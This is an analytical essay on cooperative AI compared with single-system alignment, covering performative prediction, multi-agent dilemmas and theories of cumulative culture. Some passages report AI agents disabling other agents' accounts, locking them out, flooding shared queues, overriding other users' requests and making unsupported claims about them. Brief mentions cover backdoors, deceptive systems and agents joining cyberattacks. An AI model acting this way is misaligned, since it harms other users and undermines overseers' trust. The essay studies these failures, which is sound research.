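The AI hunters earn 0 in deployment, as they did in training, so a developer who checked for a gap would find none, even though the population has lost its best outcome. Trivedi and colleagues call this danger equilibrium selection risk and measure it as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one. It seems to be a stronger reason for concern than self-undermining, because the company that deploys the system may see nothing wrong and so have no reason to correct it. Removing the AI hunters later would not help if most people had already stopped hunting stag.

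### How strongly others react

Trivedi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reaction, in which people change their behaviour, organisations change their rules or other algorithms adapt. Their examples of each, from systems already in use, leave little doubt that reactions are common, but many of the examples do not show optimisation undermining itself.

Habitual users of satellite navigation reportedly form weaker mental maps, and then depend on the device even more. This harms the users but hardly lowers the navigation company's own measure of success. Similarly, motor insurers now set some premiums by monitoring how people drive, and they gain if the monitoring makes customers drive more carefully. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high together make money for the firms that run them, at the customers' expense.

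Search engines once treated links to a page as a sign of its quality, and spammers responded by manufacturing links, which made links less reliable as a sign. On electricity grids, many automated devices may respond to a low price at the same moment and cause the peak in demand that the price was meant to prevent. Here the adapting agents can be copies of the same system, each following a rule that would work well if only one of them used it.

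One of their examples, however, suggests that an exploitable pattern can survive for some time among agents with a strong incentive to remove it. In cryptocurrency markets, the same asset sold at different prices on different exchanges, and the differences often lasted for days even though automated traders were active.

Research on performative prediction, meaning predictions that change what they predict, comes closest to measuring these reactions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose estimates of house prices directly affect what houses sell for. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too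 far in saying that such effects occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

*Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising to put a lower limit on a platform's influence over its users. Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second position's average of about 0.0233. That is a large effect for a small change of layout, but it measures how far a platform can steer people. The self-undermining argument depends on how much a system's own score falls when it exploits others harder and they react, and nobody in this literature seems to have measured that.

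The theory of performative prediction also explains why regular retraining may not help. The trading agent with *k* = 0.6 starts at full squeeze, and 60% of its partners' trade disappears. Its developers notice the poor result and retrain it on the new data, in which ordinary trade is worth only 4. The model treats this value as independent of the agent's behaviour, so the agent now expects to earn 4 + 4*x*, and full squeeze is still its best choice. However often its developers retrain it this way, it will still earn 8.

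Researchers call a policy like this performatively stable because it is the best reply to the data it produces. A performatively optimal policy is the one that scores highest when each candidate faces the data it would itself produce. Here that is *x* = 0, with a score of 10. To find it, the developers would have to try different settings and compare the full results, or model the partners' reactions directly.

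### Whether better prediction would solve the problem

An obvious objection is that others' reactions may be just one more thing to predict, in which case a sufficiently capable system will learn them as it has learned other difficult things. An agent that knew *k* would never make the mistake in the example. Trivedi and colleagues have two replies, one about the limits of foresight and the other about legitimacy.

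Some of the supposed limits are practical. Until a new system has operated at scale among people who know about it, nobody has data on what happens when it does. The number of possible combinations of behaviour is also enormous, and for games in general no known method computes an equilibrium efficiently. Both problems will probably shrink. Developers can release a system gradually and watch what happens, or test it first with partners that adapt. As for computation, a forecaster only has to predict what people will do, and if a powerful computer can't find an equilibrium, the participants probably won't find it either.

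A forecast can also become wrong because people react to it. If a traffic service announces that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that this made reliable economic forecasts impossible. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani responded by showing that if outcomes change continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after people react to it.

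They proved that such a forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives one that does not require continuity. His method learns over repeated rounds of forecasting and observing, then produces a forecaster that chooses at random among the rules it used along the way. Its forecasts match the outcomes on average, both overall and across a large set of finer tests. The method needs only about as much data as ordinary prediction, where forecasts do not affect outcomes. This largely refutes the argument that social prediction must fail because people react to it. However, the result assumes that people respond to a given forecast the same way each time, so it does not cover rivals that are also learning.

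Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still have about the highest error possible. Suppose that an event's probability is one point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below when it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and slightly over 50% is right on average, since the event then happens about half the time. Its forecasts are useless because they make the event as unpredictable as a coin toss. If it had forecast 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and its average squared error would have been 0.01 instead of about 0.25.

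The same difficulty arises with the two drivers on a road without rules. If a trusted authority announced "everyone will keep left", the forecast would come true, but so would "everyone will keep right". Better prediction therefore cannot help the authority choose between them. The choice is harder when the possible outcomes favour different people.

Rivals of similar ability also cannot predict each other perfectly, however intelligent they are. In matching pennies, if each player could predict the other's move with certainty and then act on it, both would win every round, which is impossible. Trivedi and colleagues make the related point that agents that model one another's models would continue without end unless they treated something as fixed. This limit does not apply to a system that predicts much better than the people around it, and they should worry most about that case.

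They also point out that financial markets remain hard to predict after decades of effort, and that a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues found that language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and often failed to coordinate. But markets are an extreme case, because traders compete to use up any pattern they find. The models in the study are now several generations old, and one set of failures cannot show that scale makes no difference.

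Trivedi and colleagues argue on grounds of legitimacy that, even if a system predicted everything correctly, open societies would still require consequential decisions to go through procedures in which those affected can object, add what they know and demand reasons. People also disagree about values, and any single objective settles some of those disagreements in advance. What people want also depends partly on the systems they use, so a system may satisfy wants that it created.

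Trivedi and colleagues predict that people will resist or abandon arrangements they consider illegitimate, which makes such arrangements unstable. A very good predictor would foresee the resistance and either avoid it or win people over, so this part of the argument weakens as prediction improves.

Some problems would remain even if a system could predict people perfectly. Suppose it could forecast exactly how a town would vote on where to build a reservoir. The residents could still reasonably object if it skipped the vote, because they have a claim to make the decision as well as an interest in the result. A system that could foresee how each of its possible policies would change people's wants would also be unable to tell, from prediction alone, which of those future wants it ought to serve. Someone who judges decisions only by their results will reject the residents' objection, but they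 still face the problem of which wants to serve.

If prediction improves greatly, the legitimacy reply holds up better than the one about foresight, but it supports a different conclusion. It gives a reason to deny that an agent optimised alone would be cooperating if it succeeded, but no reason to expect it to fail at its own task. If the trading agent knows that *k* is 0.6, it leaves its partners alone and earns 10, but if it knows that *k* is 0.2, it squeezes them as hard as it can and earns 12. Even with perfect knowledge of how its partners will react, it is considerate only when they are able to leave.

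## How it differs from aligning one system to one user

The trading agent that squeezed its partners was only maximising a score. Alignment research tries to make an AI system do what people intend, by shaping what it aims at and checking how it acts. In its simplest form, it succeeds when one system reliably pursues what one user wants. Cooperative AI's third claim is that this success would still leave open how several people, each with a faithful system, should deal with one another.

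### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues describe coordination between a person and the system that serves them as vertical, because the person's wishes take priority. Horizontal coordination is between parties whose preferences all count, such as two neighbours or two governments. Alignment research mostly concerns vertical coordination, while cooperative AI mostly concerns horizontal. One transaction can involve both, as when a buyer and a seller each ask their own assistant to arrange the sale of a car. Each person's relationship with their assistant is vertical, but the assistants have to settle a price between two people whose preferences both count.

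Cooperative AI takes preferences as given, so it leaves the shaping of a machine's aims to alignment research. Dafoe and colleagues point out that when alignment succeeds, the user and the machine have purely common interests, which is an edge case among cooperation problems. When alignment falls short, researchers turn to ways of controlling the machine. Neither case calls for much bargaining or trust, which Dafoe and colleagues think alignment research has given too little attention.

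People may not want an assistant that is cooperative in the everyday sense. Allan Dafoe told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that in a negotiation he would want a faithful delegate rather than a nice one. He separates a cooperative disposition, such as generosity, from cooperative skill, and says the field is about skill. The car seller's assistant shows skill if it finds out that the buyer would pay extra to have the car a week early and that the seller doesn't need it that week.

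### Ten faithful booking assistants

Suppose that ten people each have an assistant that books restaurants. An assistant can hold a spare table so that its user can choose at the last minute. The spare booking is worth 1 to that user, but it makes tables scarcer and costs each of the nine other users 0.3. The user's result depends on how many of the other assistants also book a spare:

| Other assistants that book a spare | User's result if own assistant books | User's result if it doesn't |
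|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 9 | −1.7 | −2.7 |

Each user is better off by 1 if their own assistant books a spare table, whatever the others do. All ten assistants therefore book, and every user ends up with 1 − 9 × 0.3 = −1.7, when they would all have had 0 if no assistant had booked. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. A user who checked their own assistant's work would find no fault with it, because without the spare table that user would have ended up with −2.7.

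Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw something similar when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same pattern with a shared energy reserve, where a withdrawal to meet one agent's demand reduces later service for the whole group.

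Whether the booking assistants are misaligned depends on how misalignment is defined. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) distinguishes between departing from a target fixed in advance, such as the user's intentions, and causing harm. All ten assistants are aligned by the first definition but misaligned by the second. Großmann warns that the second definition makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for anything that goes wrong.

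A developer could also fix a broader target in advance. Suppose an assistant gives its own user a weight of 1 and each of the other users a weight of *w*. It then books a spare table only if 1 is greater than 2.7*w*, which means *w* must be below about 0.37. If all ten assistants used a weight of 0.4, none would book a spare, and everyone would get 0.

But people choose their assistants. If nine assistants hold back, the tenth user gains 1 by switching to an assistant that serves only its user, and every other user has the same reason to switch. If all ten switch, they are back at −1.7. Broader alignment has moved the dilemma from the assistants' decisions to the users' choice of product. Dafoe expects something like this in bargaining, where people with a stake will deploy agents that represent them and not the social good. Consideration for strangers will probably last only if every developer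 builds it in or a rule requires it.

### Would capable assistants solve this themselves?

If the ten assistants were clever as well as faithful, they would foresee the result of their bookings and agree that nobody should hold spares. Each user would gain 1.7, so loyalty alone gives the assistants a reason to make the deal. Dafoe calls the strongest form of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, will become so good at cooperating that it solves even global coordination problems. If that is right, researchers can concentrate on alignment and leave cooperation to AGI.

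Assistants can recognize a good agreement and still fail to reach it. If nobody can enforce the agreement, each assistant still gains 1 for its user by breaking it. Even perfect enforcement may not be enough if signing is voluntary. Suppose four assistants promise not to book and six carry on. The signers' users get −0.3 × 6 = −1.8, which is worse than having no agreement. With five signers they get −1.5, which is slightly better, so a fifth assistant has reason to sign if the other four would otherwise drop the idea. A sixth does not, because signing would give its user −1.2, while staying out and booking would give 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. The agreement therefore stops at five members and removes only half of the total loss.

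The assistants could add a clause that cancels the agreement unless all ten sign, which works if everyone believes it. But if one refused, the other nine would get −0.3 each by going ahead without that assistant and −1.7 each by giving up, so a shrewd assistant would expect them to go ahead. The group lacks a way to make its threat to cancel credible. Greater intelligence helps the group find the deal, but it also helps a member exploit it.

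Dafoe adds reasons why machines might cooperate less well than people do. Humans share a biology and much of their culture, and roughly know what other humans want. An AI system's goals could be much stranger, and it might be willing to stake everything on a coin toss. It might also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour. Two systems could try to build trust by inspecting each other's internal workings, but a negotiating party has good reason to refuse, and an inspection might miss a subtle backdoor. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that AI systems also have advantages, such as much faster communication and the possibility of testing a copy of an agent to see how it will respond. These considerations make the hypothesis uncertain.

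In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for instance by disabling the other agents' accounts. With two older models, most of the 120 runs ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, one of the newest, 98% ended in a truce.

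That is a large improvement, and it supports the expectation that capable systems will resolve their conflicts. Anthropic is more cautious because models of the Mythos class often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. It concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities. The setting also favoured agreement, since all three agents were copies of one model and a truce did not require them to divide any gains. Agents from rival companies would have neither advantage.

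A more commercial version of the objection is that companies will train agents to cooperate because it pays. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that as tasks get longer, running many copies of a model in parallel will become too valuable to pass up, and those copies will need to coordinate. Dafoe accepts that almost any way of developing AI will produce some cooperative skill. He argues, as he does for alignment, that extra investment can make the skill arrive earlier. Epoch AI's argument is strongest for teams with one owner and one goal. Companies will also pay for agents that negotiate well, but they have less reason to pay for shared protocols, which would benefit their competitors equally.

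### One safe system or many interacting ones

Some critics would avoid the difficulty by having fewer systems. Trivedi and colleagues report their argument that several actors can race one another, collude or reach deadlock, and that an ecosystem nobody understands is harder to make safe than a single well-aligned system. The booking example supports this argument, since one assistant that served all ten users and gave them equal weight would make no spare bookings and need no agreement with anyone.

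*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly this comparison. It ran models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments where simulated users shared resources such as a budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some of the separate agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For food orders, it helped to make agents read their messages before ordering. The outcome scores came mechanically from activity logs, which makes the main result fairly solid, although all the users were simulated.

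Trivedi and colleagues reply that the critics compare the wrong things. A single system would still operate among people, organisations and other companies' software, but it would have been designed as if none of them would react. That is a good reply where several companies sell assistants, since no one can make them merge. It is weaker where a single system is possible. An office that orders lunch together can use one agent, and the experiment suggests that it should.

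They also argue that one system is a single point of failure, while distributed systems tend to be resilient. This holds only if the parts differ. When Anthropic started 30 agents built on the same model at the same time, 18 created a branch of the shared code with the same name. Ten booking assistants built on one model may therefore have the drawbacks of both arrangements, since they would serve ten separate interests but share the same flaws.

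A single system does not remove the horizontal problem either. If two users want the last table, somebody has to decide whose wish counts for more, and if nobody else has, the developer will have decided in advance. Dafoe suggests a compromise in which people keep their own agents but let a mediator that both sides trust settle particular disputes. Each side would tell the mediator its goals, its resources and what it would do without a deal.

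*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on an online forum about AI risk, makes a more pessimistic case for having few systems. It predicts that if many people control AGIs that obey them and can improve themselves, the number of such systems will grow until there is a disaster. The danger is that one person gives a terrible order, and better vertical alignment makes the system more likely to carry it out. Cooperation helps only if the people who control the systems can agree on limits and enforce them against anyone who refuses them.

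### What has gone wrong so far

Critics also say that researchers need not reorganise their work around catastrophic coordination failures, because AI has not yet caused one. In response, Trivedi and colleagues cite harms that have already happened, including political polarisation from recommendation algorithms, pricing programs that learned to keep prices high, and the 2010 stock market Flash Crash.

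Of these cases, the Flash Crash fits best. As Dafoe describes it, trading programs whose rules made sense in normal conditions set off a sell-off that none of the traders intended, causing trillions of dollars in paper losses before emergency measures stopped trading. It shows that systems that are sensible separately can do harm together, and that a fairly simple safeguard can contain the harm, at least in a market that an authority can halt. The pricing programs fit less well because they coordinated too well. A recommendation algorithm that polarises its users also fits less well, because it serves the platform at their expense, which is closer to a problem of whom the system is aligned with.

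Trivedi and colleagues add that waiting for proof is a mistake, because by the time a technology's consequences are undeniable, people depend on it and its problems are hard to correct. The same argument would justify precautions against nearly any new technology. It is persuasive for cheap precautions, such as funding research, but less so for overhauling how companies train their models.

More recent incidents are more alarming but fit the claim less well. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three in which groups of agents took part in real or attempted cyberattacks. He concludes that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has. In one case, hackers split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to different agents, which illustrates his point. But people directed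 that attack, and Anderson thinks the agents that joined in the incident at OpenAI were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Experiments on teams have a similar limit. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, as their title puts it, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that good behaviour instilled in one agent does not automatically carry over to a team. Großmann, who argues that alignment "does not compose", acknowledges that none of the studies he cites began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. The arithmetic of the booking example proves that faithful agents can do collective harm, but how often they will is still a matter of judgement.

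### How researchers rank the two programmes

The strongest recent statements come from position papers. In 2026 Trivedi and colleagues called the focus on getting each system's objective right "unhelpful" and wanted researchers to ask which arrangements last when everyone adapts. Großmann regards alignment as useful for controlling risk, but would spend money now on making institutions more resilient. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) calls for research on how agents affect one another, and warns that agents that would not spread misinformation alone may still amplify a false belief as a group.

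Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, would merge the two programmes. They imagine that agents acting for a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it distributed by need, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The paper calls an agent aligned only if it fits in with the other agents' objectives, respects the range of users' values and protects human well-being. The example is good, but the definition is awkward because an agent that hasn't changed could stop being aligned when another agent changes its objective.

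The Cooperative AI Foundation is more selective. Lewis Hammond presented its framework for choosing research at its 2026 summer school, where he singled out tests of how agents behave together, the detection and prevention of collusion, and "agentic inequality", roughly the gap between people with powerful agents and people without them. He also asked researchers to consider how advances in AI might change a problem's importance and whether their work could backfire. These priorities lean more towards preventing harm than finding joint gains.

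Some alignment researchers would give nearly all cooperative AI research lower priority than work on single systems. They argue that in most scenarios where competition between AI-run companies ends in disaster, someone accepts a less trustworthy system because it earns more, and that better alignment methods would reduce that temptation. They also expect coordination between aligned machines to resemble coordination between people, in which case improving existing institutions would be more useful than studying artificial agents in games.

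The argument about temptation covers many of the disaster stories but not the ten booking assistants, which all stayed loyal to their users. The advice to work on existing institutions is harder to answer, and cooperative AI partly follows it, since the field includes tools that help people reach agreement. Defenders of cooperative AI add that competition will push companies to make their systems reliable enough to serve their owners, but that everyone else needs more than this.

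Dafoe considers alignment a very good investment. He uses two imagined futures to argue that it isn't sufficient and sometimes, more strongly, that it isn't necessary. In one, researchers have solved 90% of alignment and humanity is well coordinated, so people use AI only where they can trust it. In the other, alignment is complete, but rival great powers own the obedient systems and may still fight. The first future depends on people knowing where their systems stop being trustworthy, which a deceptive system could hide. Both futures show how valuable agreement between governments would be, but leave open how much research on cooperative machines would contribute to it.

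### Where the two overlap

The programmes overlap whenever an assistant has to weigh its user's interests against someone else's. Choosing the weight *w* for the booking assistants is an alignment decision because it determines what the system aims at, but it is meant to improve the result for all ten users. The law offers another way to make that decision. At the foundation's summer school, the legal scholar Noam Kolt discussed how legal principles could inform alignment and how AI systems might be designed to follow the law. A ban on spare bookings would protect all ten users without requiring any assistant to judge how much the other users matter, much as a lawyer can serve a client wholeheartedly while following the court's rules.

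Character also matters to both alignment and cooperative AI. *Three things that confused me as a beginner*, a forum post by a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff, distinguishes cooperative AI from aligning one system to one set of values, although such alignment is often relevant to it. A commenter on the post noted that some traits belong to both. Skill at building trust, for example, depends partly on ability and partly on values, and the AI system that is best at building trust probably can't also be the best at lying. Training for honesty may therefore help with both alignment and cooperation.

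When alignment only partly succeeds, so that a machine's aims differ somewhat from its user's, their relationship becomes a mixed-motive game, and the methods that cooperative AI studies for strangers also begin to apply to it. A person might get useful work from a machine with quite different aims by offering it something it values in return, as an employer does, provided that each can hold the other to the bargain. This becomes harder as the machine becomes more powerful, because it has less to lose by breaking the agreement.

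## Why experience is said to accumulate in groups

Besides warning about what goes wrong when agents ignore one another, advocates of cooperative AI claim that useful experience accumulates in groups, so a community of learners can achieve things a single learner would not. They take this idea mainly from research on how people came to know so much.

### What people inherit

The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that straightening gnarled wood, carving barbed heads and attaching feathers are hard to work out alone, and that small errors make an arrow perform much worse. Fuegian archers relied on techniques that earlier generations had found.

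Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows because learners inherit and improve what others found. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only forwards. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas explain in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that the ratchet lets knowledge build up without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

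According to Henrich's idea of the "collective brain", as Bakshi (2026) summarises it in *What General Intelligence Requires*, the intelligence that lets humans adapt belongs to the group and not to the individual mind. If so, a society's abilities should depend on how many of its members learn from one another, as well as on what they inherit.

The evidence for the ratchet is strong. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which infants, children and adults prefer to learn from people who seem skilled or successful, and add that Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. The evidence that group size matters is more contested, and much of the dispute concerns a model that Henrich published in 2004.

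### Henrich's model of skill in a population

Suppose each of *N* learners copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner ends up worse than the expert by *a*. But learners make different mistakes and discoveries, so their results vary, with a spread of *b*, and a few surpass the expert.

Henrich draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. Its average is 0.577*b* above its most common value, so a new generation's average skill is the old expert's skill, minus *a*, plus 0.577*b*. The expert, as the best of *N* people, was on average *b* × ln *N* above the old generation's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting these together gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

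Change = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves only if the population *N* exceeds a critical size of *e* raised to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577). This critical size is about 83 when *a*/*b* is 5 and about 616 when it is 7. In a smaller population, even the best copier usually falls short of the previous expert, and the skill decays.

Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians could have been learning a given craft when Europeans arrived. The table compares that number with a population of 4,000 learners.

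| Difficulty of copying, *a*/*b* | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9*b* | +2.3*b* |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9*b* | +0.3*b* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9*b* | −0.7*b* |

Losing learners slows progress in the easier skills and reverses it in the hardest one. Progress depends on the logarithm of population size, so a population ten times as large adds 2.3*b* to progress per generation, whatever its starting size. Better teaching that reduced *a* by 2.3*b* would do just as much, so a larger population is only one way to keep skills accumulating.

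### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians later had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there were fifteen, and bone tools then disappeared, though stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich argues that isolation shrank the pool of learners below the number needed to sustain harder skills. He rejects the explanation that complex tools were useless in a cold maritime climate, because the Fuegians lived in a colder one and had nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

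Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes that Tasmanians continued to make were harder to make. If that is right, the islanders lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what Henrich's model predicts. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich calls them crude.

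Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the best person, since many studies find that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill if people learned only from a parent or only copied the majority. Henrich and colleagues answer that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If only a share *p* of learners copy the expert, the change in skill is *p* times as large, but the critical population stays the same.

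That result assumes that children lose nothing, on average, by copying their parents. If they instead lose as much as anyone else, and half of all learners still copy the expert, those learners can sustain the skill by themselves when there are more than 83 of them. The critical population therefore at most doubles, to about 167. The objection about parents weakens the model only to a limited extent, provided that some people seek out experts.

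Comparisons between societies give mixed evidence that larger populations have more complex tools. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and six found that it had no effect. Surveys reviewed in *Expanding the causal menu* found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of losing a food source predicts tool complexity better than population density does. The results also depend on how researchers define complexity. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, counted a tool as complex if its parts depended on one another, population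 size mattered much less.

Henrich and colleagues object that these comparisons use census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* gives some theoretical support for this emphasis on contact. In its model, the number of tools rises with the square of the population, or with its fourth power when people invent by combining existing tools. Two groups that merge would have 4 to 16 times as many tools as either had before, while two separate groups have at most twice as many between them. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute until someone measures contact directly.

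The experimental evidence is also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill at unfamiliar tasks. However, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found that paper planes flew farther over generations when participants could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. People who practised alone improved about as much as those who learned from one plane-maker. Having more planes to study may have overloaded participants' memory, which would be less of a problem for a computer.

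### Rivals as a source of new problems

Groups might also matter because their members pose new problems for one another. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a solitary player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, where 72 stones enclose the other 289 points, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

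When one player finds a good strategy, the other has to find a response, which gives the first player a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Researchers usually have to build new training environments by hand, but here the learners generate them for one another.

Cooperation can also produce a sequence of problems. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one tends to create another, which pushes a society towards more elaborate institutions. For example, villagers who share a pasture may overgraze it, so they appoint watchmen to punish offenders. Each villager then wants the others to pay the watchmen, and somebody has to check that the watchmen are honest.

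Without a way to preserve inventions, an autocurriculum may also cycle without making progress, as self-play sometimes does. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people escape it because they have unusually long cultural memories. In their account, population growth brings competition, competition prompts inventions, and accurate copying preserves them and lets the population grow further.

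The Go example shows that a solitary learner can run out of things to learn from one simple task, but not that it will run out of tasks. A mathematician working alone would never run out of theorems to prove. The rival also doesn't need to be a separate individual with its own history. Leibo and colleagues' most impressive example is AlphaZero, a single learner built by DeepMind that became extremely strong at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

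### The argument for plural intelligence

Evans and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from this history, arguing in a *Science* essay that the next great growth in intelligence will be plural and social, and that the idea of a single machine mind rising far above everyone else is almost certainly wrong. They hold that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Intelligence in primates grew with the size of their social groups, language let people accumulate knowledge, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could.

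They expect the next step to come from shifting combinations of people and AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a part and combine the results. They want institutions with defined roles, like judge and juror in a court, that stay the same whoever fills them, because billions of agents would be too many to correct one at a time. Governments would run AI systems that audit those of companies and other branches of government, and companies' systems would check the government's.

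The historical argument has a serious gap. Human brains cannot merge, copy themselves or grow much larger within a few generations, so working together and learning from each other was almost the only way for people to become more capable quickly. Developers can enlarge a machine, run it faster and copy what it has learned, so the limits under which intelligence grew in the historical precedents mostly don't apply to machines.

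The essay's most direct evidence about machines comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. Reasoning models learn through rewards to write out long working before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model and ordinary language models. A separate AI model then looked for conversational behaviour in the working, such as asking and answering questions or changing perspective. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered questions in about 35 percentage points more of its answers than its ordinary counterpart did, and changed perspective in 21 points more.

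To test whether this behaviour helps, the researchers took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found an internal feature that responds to conversational words such as "Oh!". They then gave the model number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 [solution: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4]. Amplifying the feature raised the share of puzzles solved from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered the share to 23.8%.

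They also trained a small model on the puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. It began to ask itself questions and to weigh one approach against another. Versions first trained on written dialogues learned faster. At an early stage they got 38% of answers correct, compared with 28% for versions first trained on single-voice solutions.

The essay concludes that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the reasoning models' advantage, but the intervention shows a causal effect only in one small model on one kind of puzzle. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, which can help someone who works alone too. The model without dialogue training eventually caught up with the one that had it. Kim and colleagues found that the small model barely improved at reconciling its different approaches, and they suggest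 that these were competing rather than combining into an effective team.

Other researchers have removed the conversational words with little harm. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that preventing models from writing "Wait" and "Hmm" shortened their reasoning without making them less useful overall. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised a longer list of words, including "but", "however" and "alternatively", and accuracy on mathematics problems barely fell. A model may still change its approach without using such words, so these results are stronger evidence against the importance of the words than against the importance of exploring alternatives.

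A model's writing may also be a poor guide to what it does internally, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Training that rewards correct answers does not ensure that the written steps form a valid derivation, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). This weakens the evidence from counting conversational behaviour, but not the evidence from amplifying the feature.

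The conversational style may come from the training text. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a very large model that swore, joked and praised itself while solving problems, and suggests that it picked this up from internet forums and people's written-out thinking. If so, the models learned the habit of arguing from human writing, whereas the essay claims they discovered it through optimisation alone.

Even on the most favourable reading of the study, the voices in a model's reasoning all come from one network and share the same training experience. The study supports the value of considering several approaches, but it doesn't show that separate learners accumulate more experience than one.

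### Whether the argument carries over to machines

Language models already inherit human culture by learning from an enormous body of human writing. Evans and colleagues call them the cultural ratchet made "computationally active". Their example supports the claim that ability rests on inherited knowledge, but it also shows that a single model can inherit that knowledge without joining a group of learners.

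Machines can also copy a skill without losing any of it. Henrich notes that perfect copying makes both *a* and *b* zero, so skill does not change. A thousand identical copies would preserve a skill indefinitely, but they would have to try different things to improve it. Developers can keep a new version if it is better and return to the saved one if it is worse, so no critical population is needed to keep skill from falling.

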